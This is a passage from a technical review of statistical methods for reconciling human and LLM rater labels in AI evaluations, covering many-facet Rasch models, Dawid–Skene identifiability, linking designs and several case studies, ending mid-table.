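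Adding transcripts doesn't remove this bias, because each one adds another unknown quality to estimate. *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE* calls this the Neyman–Scott inconsistency. If R raters all give a pass/fail label to every transcript and differ little in severity, their severity estimates are too far apart by a factor of about R / (R − 1), an excess of 25% for five raters and 11% for ten. The Winsteps documentation says the bias is almost always smaller than the standard error, and recommends measuring it by simulating datasets from the fitted values and refitting the model to them. That claim is reasonable for examinations, where each candidate gets many scores, but a team with 5,000 transcripts and two labels on each would have a small standard error and a large bias.

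*Conditional estimation* extends the pass/fail calculation. It compares the labels on each transcript given the transcript's total score, so the transcript's quality cancels out. The R package *immer* (Robitzsch and Steinfeld, 2024) provides a version for multiple ratings.

*Marginal estimation* assumes that quality follows some distribution across transcripts, usually a normal one, and averages over it, much as Dawid–Skene sums over the possible classes. This removes the Neyman–Scott problem, but the results now depend on the assumed distribution. Winsteps' *JMLE is inconsistent!* argues that this distribution may not match the real one, which is a reasonable concern for AI transcripts, since most may be nearly faultless and a few very bad. It also argues that the alternatives to joint estimation combine all the facets into two and separate them again afterwards, but this depends on the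 software. *Estimation and Diagnostics for Many-Facet Measurement Models* (2026), the manual of another R package, describes marginal and joint estimation with any number of facets.

The methods also differ on transcripts that get the top score from every rater. Joint estimation can't give such a transcript a finite quality estimate, because a higher value always fits slightly better. Marginal estimation can still give a finite estimate because it also uses an assumed distribution of quality. Eckes had 18 essay writers with all-top or all-bottom scores, and a capable AI system might get full marks on most of its transcripts.

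Winsteps advises at least 30 observations for each rater, transcript or criterion, and at least 10 in each category of the scale. Few evaluations could collect 30 labels per transcript, but an evaluator who wants the raters' severities or a system's average quality can accept imprecise estimates for individual transcripts.

### Severity-adjusted scores

A quality of 0.5 logits means little to most readers, so analysts usually convert it back to the original scale. They put the transcript's estimated quality into the equation with the average severity and average difficulty, and calculate the expected score, which Rasch analysts call a *fair average*. The transcript in the worked example has a fair average of 1.21 when average severity and difficulty are zero, whichever rater read it.

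The adjustment can be large even when raters are trained. The severities of Eckes's 18 examiners spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the spread in essay quality. One candidate was rated by the two most severe examiners and averaged 4.33 on a scale from 2 to 5. The candidate's fair average was 4.84, which rounds to 5 instead of 4. The adjustment changed the final level of 53 candidates (17.3%), lowering 41 and raising 12.

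*A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) reports similar cases in a certification examination for laboratory technicians. Fifteen judges scored 287 candidates, with three judges per candidate. One candidate scored 25 points out of 45 and another scored 33, but after the adjustment their estimates were almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.41 logits. A pass mark of 30 on the raw scores would have failed the first and passed the second.

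Adjusted scores for individuals are still uncertain. The candidate with 25 points had 15 scores and a standard error of 0.27 logits. The candidate whom Eckes's adjustment moved up a level had six scores and a standard error of 0.81 logits. A transcript with one or two labels will usually have an even larger standard error, so the adjustment is more useful for estimating a system's average over many transcripts than for judging a single transcript.

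*Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* argues that training does not easily change how raters see a performance, and that correcting for their severity is fairer and more manageable than trying to train them to the same standard. Correction requires each rater to be consistent, so Eckes endorses training raters for consistency and using the model to correct for stable differences in severity.

### Shared and separate thresholds

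The basic equation uses the same thresholds for every rater and criterion, but analysts can let them vary. The table shows how many threshold parameters each version needs for a three-step scale, ten raters and five criteria, if each set of thresholds sums to zero.

| Thresholds | Term in the equation | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all | t_k | 1 |
| Separate for each criterion | t_ck | 5 |
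| Separate for each rater | t_rk | 10 |
| Separate for each rater on each criterion | t_crk | 50 |

Criterion-specific thresholds make sense when the categories mean different things on different questions. For example, "partly followed the instruction" might cover a wide range of behaviour and "partly accurate" a narrow one. The extra parameters made little difference for the German essays, where corresponding thresholds on Eckes's three criteria were at most 0.3 logits apart, while neighbouring thresholds on the same criterion were more than 3 logits apart.

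Rater-specific thresholds can describe a rater who avoids the extremes. Linacre and colleagues compared separate thresholds for each judge with shared thresholds in the technicians' examination. The most severe judge gave a 2 for 41% of performances and a 3 for 50%, while the most lenient gave a 2 for 16% and a 3 for 76%. With separate thresholds, the range of the judges' severities doubled from 0.86 to 1.72 logits. These figures measure each judge's severity at the boundary between 2 and 3, so they may exaggerate the differences over the whole scale. The order of the candidates hardly changed, with a rank correlation of .998 between the two sets of results.

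Separate thresholds are therefore worth fitting when the goal is to understand the judges, though shared thresholds would have ranked the candidates almost as well. This may not hold for AI evaluation, because the 15 judges were well trained and each scored a roughly random sample of candidates. A mixed group of crowd workers and LLM judges could differ far more in how they use the scale.

### Checking raters and categories

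The fitted model gives an expected score and a variance for every label. The *standardised residual* is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the standard deviation. In the worked example, the rater of severity 0 has an expected score of 1.21 and a standard deviation of 0.64. If this rater gives the transcript a 0, the residual is −1.9, which is surprising but plausible.

Two statistics summarise each rater's residuals. *Outfit* is the unweighted average of their squares. *Infit* weights each square by the variance of the label, so labels whose score was nearly certain count for less. Both should be close to 1. Values well above 1 mean the rater's labels are more erratic than the model predicts, and values well below 1 mean they are too predictable, as when a rater gives nearly everything the middle score.

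Suppose a rater gives 99 scores that fit the model perfectly on average, with the same variance as in the worked example, and then gives a 0 to an excellent transcript of quality 4, perhaps by clicking the wrong button. That label's squared residual is about 82, which raises outfit from 1 to 1.81 but infit only to 1.09. A high outfit with a normal infit therefore suggests a few strange labels, which someone should check, while a high infit suggests that the rater is erratic throughout. Linacre's rule of thumb accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, and some researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3.

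Infit and outfit compare a rater with the other raters more than with the truth. If all the raters became equally careless, their labels would follow quality less closely and the fitted model would place the transcripts closer together on the scale, but both statistics could stay near 1.

*Separation reliability* measures how much of the variation in a set of estimates is real:

separation reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error / observed variance)

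In the technicians' examination, the judges' severities had a standard deviation of 0.24 logits and standard errors of about 0.09, so the separation reliability was about 0.85. The word "reliability" is misleading for severities, because a high value means that the raters really do differ in severity. For transcripts, a high value is good because it means the labels can distinguish good transcripts from bad ones.

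The thresholds also need checking. If the threshold between 0 and 1 lies above the one between 1 and 2, they are *disordered*, and 1 is not the most likely score at any level of quality. With thresholds of +1 and −1, for instance, a transcript of quality 0 gets a 0 about 42% of the time, a 2 equally often, and a 1 only 16% of the time.

Analysts disagree about what disordered thresholds mean. The usual advice is to treat them as a sign that the scale isn't working and to merge categories. Sachdeva and Boudol found disordered thresholds on five of the questions they gave to language models, and suggest merging one or two neighbouring answers in the milder cases. Bradley and Massof (2018), in *Method of successive dichotomizations*, object that merging categories amounts to manipulating the data to suit the model. They treat a rating scale as a line divided into intervals by ordered thresholds,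 and propose a model in which the thresholds are always in order.

Eckes also notes that the Rasch model doesn't require ordered thresholds. Even when they are disordered, the odds of a higher score against the one below it rise with quality, so a 1 is still evidence of a better transcript than a 0. Disorder means that the middle category covers too little of the scale to be the most likely score at any level of quality. Raters may have misunderstood the category, or it may describe something rare. If the average estimated quality of the transcripts rises from one category to the next, merging the categories would lose information.

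### Must the data fit the model?

When a model fits badly, most statisticians would try a different one, but Rasch analysts tend to look for the fault in the data. According to Winsteps, the latent variable is the truth, and labels that don't accord with the model give a distorted picture of it. Sachdeva and Boudol, more mildly, treat poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the concept being measured, and hold that analysts should not adjust the model to remove it.

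The pass/fail calculation explains this position. Quality cancelled because both raters' log-odds rise with quality at the same rate. If A's rose twice as fast as B's, because A distinguishes good transcripts from bad ones more sharply, quality would stay in the ratio. A could then be harsher than B on poor transcripts and more lenient on good ones, so which rater is more severe would depend on the transcript. We would lose what Rasch called *specific objectivity*, the property that a comparison between two raters gives the same result whichever transcripts we use. *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity* derives the model from this requirement. Rasch's followers hold that a model without this property may describe the labels better but doesn't measure anything.

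Real raters differ in how sharply they judge, but the many-facet Rasch model assumes they are all equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises even extended versions of the model for this assumption, and more general models let consistency vary. Removing raters who fit the model badly can also remove the wrong people. If only one rater understands security, that rater's labels may look erratic because they reflect flaws the others can't see.

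Which side is right depends partly on what the evaluator can change. An examination board can rewrite a question, retrain its judges and test the scale again next year, so a strict standard of fit helps it improve the test. A team that already has 10,000 labels and needs a failure rate this week can't do any of that, so it is better off using a model that allows for the differences between its raters, or reporting that the fit is poor.

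### Severity in the DICES safety ratings

A severe rater gives lower categories, whatever they stand for. When a high score means good work, a severe rater is strict in the everyday sense. But many safety questions use higher categories for more harm, so a "severe" rater flags *less*. In the study by Sachdeva and Boudol, a higher answer means a more hateful comment. Severity correlated at .52 with an index of general capability across 33 language models, so the more capable models tended to report less hate speech, although the word "severity" suggests they reported more.

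The same problem appears in the 2025 analysis by Niu and colleagues, which applied the model to DICES, a public set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. They used a part of the dataset in which people had tried to provoke a language model into unsafe replies, and randomly selected five raters and 100 conversations. Every rater had read every conversation. The analysis covered six questions about harm, each answered no (0), unsure (1) or yes (2).

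The raters' severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, a large difference of 2.49 logits. If the rater at −0.83 is equally likely to answer "unsure" or "yes" to a question, the rater at 1.66 answers "yes" only 8% of the time when choosing between those two. Niu and colleagues call the rater at 1.66 the most severe but report that this person detected minimal harm, so in the everyday sense this rater was the most lenient towards the chatbot.

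All five raters had acceptable fit, with infit between 0.89 and 1.16 and outfit between 0.59 and 0.84. Each seems to have applied their own standard fairly consistently, even though pairs of raters gave the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time. The separation reliability was 0.99, so the differences in severity are not noise. Niu and colleagues add that the raters fall into at least ten distinct levels of severity. Five raters can occupy at most five levels, but the index behind that statement can exceed the number of raters because it compares the spread of the estimates with their standard errors.

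"Unsure" was not the most likely answer at any level of harm, and Niu and colleagues suggest dropping it or defining it better. Its rarity alone may explain this result, since only 6% of the 36,400 overall ratings described in *DICES Dataset* (2023) were "unsure".

The most important finding is that the six questions may not measure a single thing. Niu and colleagues looked for patterns in the model's residuals, which should have little structure if one scale of harm explains the answers. The strongest pattern accounted for 27% of the remaining variance, and they concluded that the questions measure several distinct dimensions. A single harm score per conversation would then combine dimensions that should be kept separate, and a single severity per rater would hide that someone can be strict about bias and lenient about misinformation.

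That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than Niu and colleagues suggest. By their own rule of thumb, a second dimension becomes a concern when a pattern in the residuals has the strength of at least two questions. If the six questions are the variables in this analysis, 27% of the variance corresponds to about 1.6 questions, which is below that threshold. The questions also aren't separate judgements. According to *DICES Dataset*, the overall rating is computed from the other answers, and a single "yes" makes the conversation unsafe. The Rasch model doesn't allow for this dependence, which can create patterns in the residuals by itself. The article also contains remnants of an analysis of different data, including a description of a nine-point scale. A better test would leave out the overall rating and use more than five of the dataset's 123 raters.

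## What each model can recover when raters read different transcripts

All five raters in the DICES analysis had read all 100 conversations. Few AI evaluations can do that. A company with 10,000 transcripts and ten raters will usually give each transcript to one or two of them, so it needs to know which assignments still let a model separate differences between raters from differences between transcripts. A Rasch model can do this with two labels on some of the transcripts, as long as the overlaps connect all the raters in one network. Dawid–Skene usually needs some transcripts with three labels, or outside knowledge.

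### Why two labels per transcript are not enough for Dawid–Skene

Three raters are enough for a yes/no label if they all read every transcript, by Walter and Irwig's count of unknowns and proportions. Two labels per transcript are not enough, even if a company has many raters and keeps changing the pairs. Suppose ten raters work in pairs, and every possible pair shares thousands of transcripts. The data then give ten figures for how often each rater says "yes" and 45 for how often two raters both say it. The error rates are still not identifiable, even though there are 55 figures for 21 unknowns.

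To see why, let p be the prevalence of violations. For rater i, let f_i be the false-alarm rate (the share of clean transcripts the rater flags) and d_i the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A rater who guesses has a d of 0 and a perfect rater has a d of 1. Under conditional independence,

share of "yes" from rater i: m_i = f_i + p d_i

share of "yes" from both i and j: m_i m_j + p(1 − p) d_i d_j

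Double rating provides no other information. If we change p, we can multiply every rater's d by the same factor so that p(1 − p) d_i d_j stays the same for every pair. We can then adjust each false-alarm rate to restore m_i to its old value. This changes the prevalence and the error rates without changing the pairwise data.

Suppose half the transcripts contain a violation, and every rater flags 80% of the violations and 20% of the clean transcripts. Two raters will both say "yes" to 34% of transcripts, both say "no" to 34% and disagree on 32%. Now suppose only 30% of the transcripts contain a violation, and every rater flags about 96% of the violations and 30% of the clean transcripts. The three figures are again 34%, 34% and 32%. Any prevalence between about 26% and 74% can fit these figures exactly, given the right flagging rates. Outside that range, one of the flagging rates would have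 to be below 0% or above 100%.

The range can be narrower, as in the opening example of A, B and C, where A caught every violation, B flagged 5% of clean transcripts and the true prevalence was 20%. If these three had worked only in pairs, any prevalence from 20% to about 31% would fit the data. At 31%, A would miss 15% of violations and B would flag no clean transcripts. Prevalence can't be below 20% because A would then have to catch more than 100% of violations.

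*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) shows that the pairwise data leave only the prevalence undetermined. Once we know it, we can calculate every rater's detection and clearance rates. This holds if at least three raters do better or worse than chance and each has shared transcripts with the others. If A shares transcripts with B, and B with C, but A shares none with C, knowing the prevalence is not enough, because we could raise B's d and lower A's and C's by the same factor without changing the pairwise data the model predicts.

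According to *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), pairwise data are still enough to rank raters by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection and clearance rates. Changing the prevalence multiplies every d by the same factor, so the order stays the same. A company that only wants to know which raters to keep therefore doesn't need a third label, but it can't get a failure rate from pairwise data.

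### What supplies the missing number

A third label on some transcripts distinguishes the two cases above. The table shows the expected results if three raters read the same 1,000 transcripts.

| Raters who say "yes" | Prevalence 50%, rates 80% and 20% | Prevalence 30%, rates 96% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 260 | 284 |
| Two | 240 | 169 |
| One | 240 | 311 |
| None | 260 | 236 |

Jaffe and colleagues derive the general rule. For each transcript, they subtract each rater's average label from that rater's label (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and multiply the three differences. Averaging these products over all transcripts gives p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) d_i d_j d_k. The pairwise figures lack the factor 1 − 2p, so comparing them with this average gives the prevalence, p. The calculation assumes that all three raters are conditionally independent.

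If the pairwise figures are already precise, about 200 transcripts with three labels each are usually enough in this example to distinguish a prevalence of 50% from 30%, but distinguishing 50% from 45% takes nearly 4,000.

Many teams already have some of the third labels they need, because they send disagreements to another rater. In the example, two raters disagree on 32% of transcripts in both cases, but the third rater says "yes" to 50% of the disputed transcripts in one case and 35% in the other. The tie-breaking labels are therefore very informative if the analyst puts all three labels into the model, not just the final verdict.

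Gold transcripts also work, and a few may be enough because only one number is missing. If 50 gold violations show that a rater catches about 80% of violations, not 96%, the prevalence in the example must be near 50%. A random sample of transcripts with trusted labels would give the prevalence directly. Gold violations used to measure a detection rate should be about as hard to spot as other violations. If the company picks flagrant ones, it will overestimate the detection rate and so underestimate the prevalence.

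The last possibility is to have very good raters. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, prove that pairs are enough if, for each class, some rater almost never puts a transcript from another class into it. With two classes, this means one rater who hardly ever flags a clean transcript and one, not necessarily the same person, who hardly ever passes a violation. In the example of A, B and C, A already meets the second requirement. If B never flagged a clean transcript, the range of possible prevalences would shrink to a single value.

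A company doesn't know in advance who its best raters are. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest having every pair of raters label some transcripts in common, so that everyone overlaps with the best rater. They also give a weaker condition for groups with no near-perfect rater, but it only helps with three or more classes, because with two it is equivalent to the first requirement.

Pairs of raters are generally less informative when there are more classes. Suppose we collapse the scores 0, 1 and 2 into yes/no questions in every possible way ("is it a 0?", "is it a 1?" and so on). Jaffe and colleagues prove that the raters' averages and pairwise covariances on these questions don't determine the full confusion matrices, even if we know how common each class is. They determine how often each rater is right about each class, but not which wrong class the rater chooses.

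Identifiable parameters can still be hard to estimate. Ibrahim and colleagues had ten machine-learning classifiers each label a random half of the items in a four-class dataset, so many items had three or more labels. Majority vote alone put 5% of the items in the wrong class. EM started from majority vote got 66% wrong, while EM started from their pairwise estimates got 4% wrong. Such a large failure looks like a numerical breakdown, and they report that EM started from majority vote became unstable on sparse simulated data. On five sets of crowd workers' labels, the two starting points gave error rates within a percentage point of each other. Comparing the fitted classes with a majority vote is an easy way to catch this kind of failure.

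### How shared transcripts link raters on a Rasch scale

In a Rasch model, two labels per transcript are enough to compare two raters. As the pass/fail calculation showed, the difference in severity between A and B depends only on how often each passes a transcript that the other fails. The prevalence problem doesn't arise because the model has no separate false-alarm rate to estimate. The model doesn't need a third label because it assumes that all raters are equally consistent.

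The model can also compare two raters who have never read the same transcript, by adding up differences through other raters. If B is 1 logit more severe than A, and C is 0.5 logits more severe than B, then C is 1.5 logits more severe than A. A design is *connected* if a chain of shared transcripts links every rater to every other. The model can then put all the raters and transcripts on one scale. This includes transcripts with only one label, because we can estimate their rater's severity from other transcripts.

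Now suppose A and B read only coding transcripts and C and D read only support transcripts. Every transcript has two labels, but no transcript has labels from both pairs. The probability of each score depends on quality minus severity, so we can add 1 to the quality of every support transcript and to the severity of C and D without changing any probability. If support transcripts score higher, the system may be better at support than at coding, or C and D may be more lenient than A and B. The labels fit both explanations equally well, and more labels from the same assignment won't distinguish them.

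Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains that the Facets software checks whether the design is connected and lists which raters and transcripts belong together. If the design is disconnected, Facets gives a warning but still prints an estimate for everyone, and these estimates are one of infinitely many solutions. Comparisons within a group are valid, and the standard errors and fit statistics look normal, so an analyst who ignores the warning has no other sign that anything is wrong.

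Other fitting methods may give no warning. Marginal estimation usually assumes that all transcripts come from one distribution of quality. In a disconnected design, this assumption forces the coding and support transcripts to have the same average quality, so the model attributes the whole difference between the groups' scores to the raters. The software returns a single answer, but that answer can't settle the main question of whether the system is worse at coding, because the model already assumes equal average quality.

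Connecting the raters may not be enough if the model has other facets. In an example from Winsteps, two judges rate every second person together, which connects the judges, but one group of people performs only task X and the other performs only task Y. We can't tell whether the first group is less able or task X is harder. The same would happen if a company tested one AI system only on coding tasks and another only on support tasks, even if every rater read every transcript.

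A link between raters can also fail because of the labels they give. If rater A passes 50 transcripts that rater B fails, and B never passes one that A fails, the estimated difference in their severity is infinite. Winsteps therefore treats two pass/fail raters as connected only if each has scored higher than the other at least once, either directly on a shared transcript or indirectly through other raters.

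### Chains, common transcripts, anchors and random assignment

The simplest way to connect raters is to vary the pairings. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric*, an article on clinical examinations, recommends giving each performance to at least two raters and changing the combinations several times. If the pairs stayed fixed, they would be disconnected from each other, however many transcripts they read.

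The music study *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* used a more regular pattern. Each of its 99 raters judged four pieces, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next. The last rater shared two with the first, so the raters formed a ring.

Long chains give weak comparisons between distant raters because errors accumulate across the links. If the difference between neighbouring raters has a standard error of 0.35 logits, the difference between the two ends of a chain of ten raters has a standard error of √9 × 0.35, or about 1.05. Closing the chain into a ring reduces the largest standard error to about 0.55, because two routes now connect any two raters. In a ring of 99, the standard error for raters on opposite sides is about five times that for neighbours. These designs are fine for estimating the average quality of many items, but poor for determining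 which of two distant raters is more severe.

When every rater reads a common set of transcripts, the raters can be compared directly instead of through long chains, but ten raters then use ten labels on each common transcript. The common set also helps Dawid–Skene because each of its transcripts has at least three labels. The error rates would be unidentifiable if the raters were linked only by a chain of pairs.

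*Anchoring* means fixing some values in advance. An evaluator can fix the quality of gold transcripts at scores that experts have agreed on, or fix a rater's severity at its value from an earlier round. Any error in these values becomes an error in the comparison. If a rater has become 0.5 logits more lenient since the last round and is the only link between rounds, the new transcripts will seem 0.5 logits better than they are.

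Random assignment can link raters without any shared transcripts. If each rater gets a random sample from the same pool, the samples should have nearly the same average quality, so the analyst can set those averages equal and treat the remaining difference between raters' scores as a difference in severity. The Winsteps term for this is *group anchoring*.

Comparing raters on separate random samples of transcripts can be more precise than comparing them on a smaller shared set. Suppose two raters each read 1,000 random transcripts and fail about 20% of them. The standard error of the difference between their failure rates is about 1.8 percentage points. If they instead read the same 100 transcripts and disagree on 30 of them, the standard error is about 5.5 points.

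Random assignment can only link raters who draw from the same pool of transcripts. If one panel reads all the coding transcripts and the other reads all the support transcripts, random assignment within each panel doesn't help the analyst estimate the difference between the panels. Random assignment also doesn't help much with Dawid–Skene. The analyst can see how often each rater says "yes" to similar transcripts, but without overlap can't tell correct "yes" answers from false alarms.

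Winsteps suggests checking the design before labelling starts by running made-up labels through the software. It also makes sense to check again during labelling, because swapping two raters between panels then is easier than calling them back later.

### How many shared transcripts are enough?

Simulations of examinations suggest that a few shared performances can be enough to link raters. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, varied the number and type of shared performances in sparse designs. With fewer shared performances, the estimates for examinees and tasks hardly changed, while those for raters changed somewhat more. According to a summary in Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, estimates based on three, six or eight shared performances per examiner had correlations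 of 0.99 or higher.

Yeates and colleagues found less reassuring results with real examiners. In a practical examination for 113 medical students, eight groups of examiners each saw different students. To link the groups, 73 examiners also scored four videos each. The researchers then recalculated each student's adjustment (the adjusted score minus the raw score) using fewer videos. The median correlation with the four-video adjustments was 0.93 for three videos, 0.85 for two and 0.52 for one.

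Even these figures are inflated, because the reduced sets share some videos with the full set. When Yeates and colleagues compared adjustments based on two videos with those based on the other two, the median correlation was only 0.58. By the Spearman–Brown formula for doubling a test's length, the reliability of the adjustments from all four videos would be roughly 0.73.

The two studies are compatible because final scores consist mostly of the students' own performance, so they can correlate almost perfectly even when the adjustments are noisy. The high correlations are relevant to ranking systems that differ a lot, but the reliability of the adjustment matters more when deciding whether a gap between two systems comes from their raters.

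The number needed also depends on how sparse the labels are. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, simulated two rounds of testing with different examinees but some shared raters and tasks. Uto counted a link as accurate if the errors were about as small as they would be if there were no difference between the rounds to correct for.

When every rater scored everything, two common tasks and one common rater were enough to link the rounds in the main scenario. With 100 examinees, ten raters and two labels per performance, linking them took about six common raters and tasks in total. With 1,000 examinees and 20 raters, it took 12. When about half of the common raters and tasks changed slightly between rounds, adding one or two more was usually enough.

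These numbers don't transfer directly to AI transcripts. An examiner may give one performance many scores on a scale with several steps, while a rater may give a transcript a single "yes" or "no". If two raters disagree on 30% of their shared transcripts, equally often in each direction, 100 shared transcripts give a standard error of about 0.37 logits for the difference in severity. Near a failure rate of 20%, this standard error is about six percentage points. Halving it takes 400 shared transcripts. If the raters disagree on only 10%, the standard error with 100 shared transcripts is 0.63 logits.

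The choice of shared transcripts also matters. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (Myford, 2000), all the raters in a session of a spoken English test scored six benchmark recordings. Even small sets of these recordings connected the raters, but high-scoring recordings gave the most stable links and low-scoring ones the least. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* (Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) recommends a large common set that covers the whole scale. Covering the whole scale is safer for AI evaluation, since a set of excellent transcripts would reveal little about how raters treat violations.

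Casabianca and colleagues also tested whether an automated scoring engine could link the raters. An engine can score everything, so it overlaps with every human rater at almost no cost. But its scores did not connect the raters adequately, and a design with two human scores connected them better than one with a human score and an engine score. This is a reason for caution about using a single LLM judge to link separate groups of human raters, although LLM judges differ from older scoring engines. If the judge is harsher on code than on support conversations, and nothing else links the two groups, all of that difference will appear as a difference between the contexts.

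The type of link seems to matter less for detecting unusual raters. Wind and Jones (2019), in *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, simulated raters who were too severe, were too lenient or used the middle categories too often. They could detect all three kinds of rater with each of three types of incomplete design, though some indicators were more sensitive than others.

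### Panels that share no transcripts

Suppose raters A, B and C all read the coding transcripts, while D, E and F all read the support transcripts. Dawid–Skene can be fitted to each panel separately, with seven unknowns and seven proportions. It can estimate every rater's error rates and how often the system fails in each context, say in 20% of coding transcripts and 10% of support transcripts. A Rasch model gives only relative severities within each panel, so it can't compare the contexts without a link between the panels.

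This apparent advantage of Dawid–Skene depends on both panels meaning the same thing by "violation". Suppose the true rate is 20% in both contexts, but D, E and F learned an older policy that excuses half of the violations. Because they will agree with one another about the narrower class, the model will estimate a failure rate of 10% and low error rates for all three, as it would if the system really were better at support.

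When nothing links the panels, the Rasch model also can't distinguish a lenient panel from a good set of transcripts. A Rasch program can detect the missing link and warn the analyst, but nothing in a Dawid–Skene fit would trigger such a warning, because each panel's parameters are identifiable. The Dawid–Skene model also requires raters to do better than chance in each panel separately. Otherwise, it could swap the classes in one panel and not in the other.

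Having both panels read a shared sample of transcripts would show whether they define violations differently. If A, B and C flag 40 of the shared transcripts and D, E and F flag only 20 of those, their definitions probably differ. The sample should include many likely violations, because the panels could agree on hundreds of clean transcripts and still interpret the policy differently.

### An AI interviewer whose raters changed

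*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes an evaluation that a new rater joined partway through. The company micro1 uses an AI agent to interview job candidates by video. Between March and August 2026, its raters scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. They checked items in nine areas, such as latency, audio quality and conversation structure, and the main score was the average across those areas. One rater scored every batch and was the only rater until 21 May. A second then joined and scored about half of each later batch. A third scored 47 recordings in one batch.

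The second rater scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first in the same batches. Batch differences explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batches and raters together explained 16.2%. The agent's raw scores barely rose over the period, by 0.002 standard deviations per month. Adjusted for the raters, they rose by 0.102 per month. The agent seems to have improved just as a more severe rater took on half of the scoring, and the two changes almost cancelled out in the raw scores.

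Zhang and Esposito's linear model treats each score as the sum of a batch effect, a rater effect and noise, so the difference between raters is the same number of points however good the agent is. In a Rasch model, that difference would shrink as scores approached the maximum. This could matter here, because most of the nine areas got full marks in over 90% of recordings. But the gap between the two raters ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they shared, with no clear trend.

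The link between the raters is also weaker than the abstract's phrase "overlapping human reviewers" suggests. The analysis has 2,611 scores for 2,611 recordings, so the raters shared batches but apparently not recordings. The adjustment is valid only if the recordings that different raters scored within a batch were equally good on average, and Zhang and Esposito don't report that the company assigned recordings at random.

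The main results could also arise if the two raters were equally severe and the agent never improved, but the second rater always got the harder half of each batch. The second rater's scores would then be lower, the first rater's scores would rise in May when the harder recordings went to the second rater, and the overall average would stay flat. Zhang and Esposito show that the trend is similar (0.124) when they use only the first rater's scores, and that the gap between the raters is fairly stable, but neither check rules out this explanation.

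Other details make it unlikely that the second rater had harder recordings. The second rater was much harsher on matters of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, but reported frozen video at a similar rate to the first. Harder recordings should have contained more frozen video. The second rater also reported critical failures less often, in 2.0% of recordings against 5.0%, and support tickets about interviews fell over the same period relative to tickets about other technical problems. A difference in how the two raters judged is therefore the better explanation.

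The size of the improvement is less certain. The largest change was in conversation structure, where the share of interviews with a fault fell from 63% to 23%. Most of that fall came between 9 May and 1 June, around the time the second rater joined. If the first rater's standards also changed then, perhaps after discussing the criteria with the new colleague, the change would appear in the model's estimates as an improvement in the agent. Having both raters score some of the same recordings would have shown how they differed, and having the first rater rescore a few old recordings would have shown whether that rater's standards had changed.

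### Nineteen systems on separate scales

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish re-ranked news summarisers using 19 separate Rasch fits, and two models trained on human feedback moved above T5. A joint model with the summariser as a facet was "not estimable due to identification issues".

They don't say what those issues were. One common cause is that each summary belongs to only one summariser. If a model has a term for the quality of each summary and another for the quality of its summariser, we can raise the summariser's quality by 1 and lower the quality of all its summaries by 1 without changing any probability. Winsteps describes the same problem in a model with terms for each student and for the student's gender. Fixing the average of the summary terms at zero within each summariser solves the problem, and the summariser's term then represents its average quality.

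Fitting each system separately avoids the error message, but the resulting quality estimates may not be comparable. Suppose two systems both have a quality of 1 logit. Rater A has a severity of 0, rater B of 1 and rater C of −1. A and B score the first system, and A and C score the second. If each fit sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, the first system gets a quality of 0.5 and the second gets 1.5. The second system seems a whole logit better only because its raters were more lenient. The separate fits don't use the link that A provides by scoring both systems.

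Fitting each system separately can therefore correct for how that system's raters divided the work, but not for which raters it had. If the same 15 people scored all 19 systems, and each person was equally severe towards every system, the zero points of the fits would agree. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the same rater's estimated severity varied between systems, though many of the estimates came from small samples and may be mostly noise. They also gave each rater separate thresholds in each fit, so the spacing of the categories can change from one system to the next.

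Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read. If every rater had done so, a harsh rater would have lowered all the systems' raw averages by similar amounts, and severity could hardly have changed their order. Not every rater can have done so, because 6,312 ratings of 639 articles is only about ten per article. But the closer the raters came to doing so, the more likely it is that the new ranking comes from the separate scales and not from the removal of rater bias.

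Two analyses of the same data could help settle this. An analyst could estimate one severity and one set of thresholds for each rater from all 19 systems together, then hold these values fixed while estimating the quality of each system. A simpler check would compare only scores that the same rater gave to different summaries of the same article, because a constant severity largely cancels in the difference between them. If the two models trained on human feedback still ranked above T5, the case for the new ranking would be much stronger.

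## Ordinal models that combine severity with category errors

A single severity per rater can't describe everything people do with a seven-point scale, so Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also gave each rater separate thresholds. A Dawid–Skene confusion matrix can describe far more, but it has K(K − 1) free parameters per rater for a scale with K categories, or 42 on a seven-point scale. It also ignores the order of the categories, so the tendency to mistake a 0 for a 1 more often than for a 2 has to be estimated from each rater's labels. Several models fall between a single severity and a full confusion matrix in flexibility.

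### Error patterns outside the Rasch model

To compare the two basic models, suppose that every transcript has a quality of −3 logits if its true class is 0, 0 logits if it is 1, and 3 logits if it is 2. The thresholds are −1 and +1. The table shows the percentages of 0s, 1s and 2s that each of five raters gives to transcripts in each class. The first two raters' percentages come from the Rasch equation, and the other three raters have confusion matrices that the basic Rasch model can't produce.

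| True class | Average severity | One logit more severe | Erratic | Avoids the ends | Trusts the agent's closing message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 / 12 / 0 | 95 / 5 / 0 | 61 / 31 / 8 | 62 / 38 / 0 | 65 / 5 / 30 |
| 1 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 47 / 47 / 6 | 29 / 41 / 29 | 7 / 86 / 7 | 10 / 80 / 10 |
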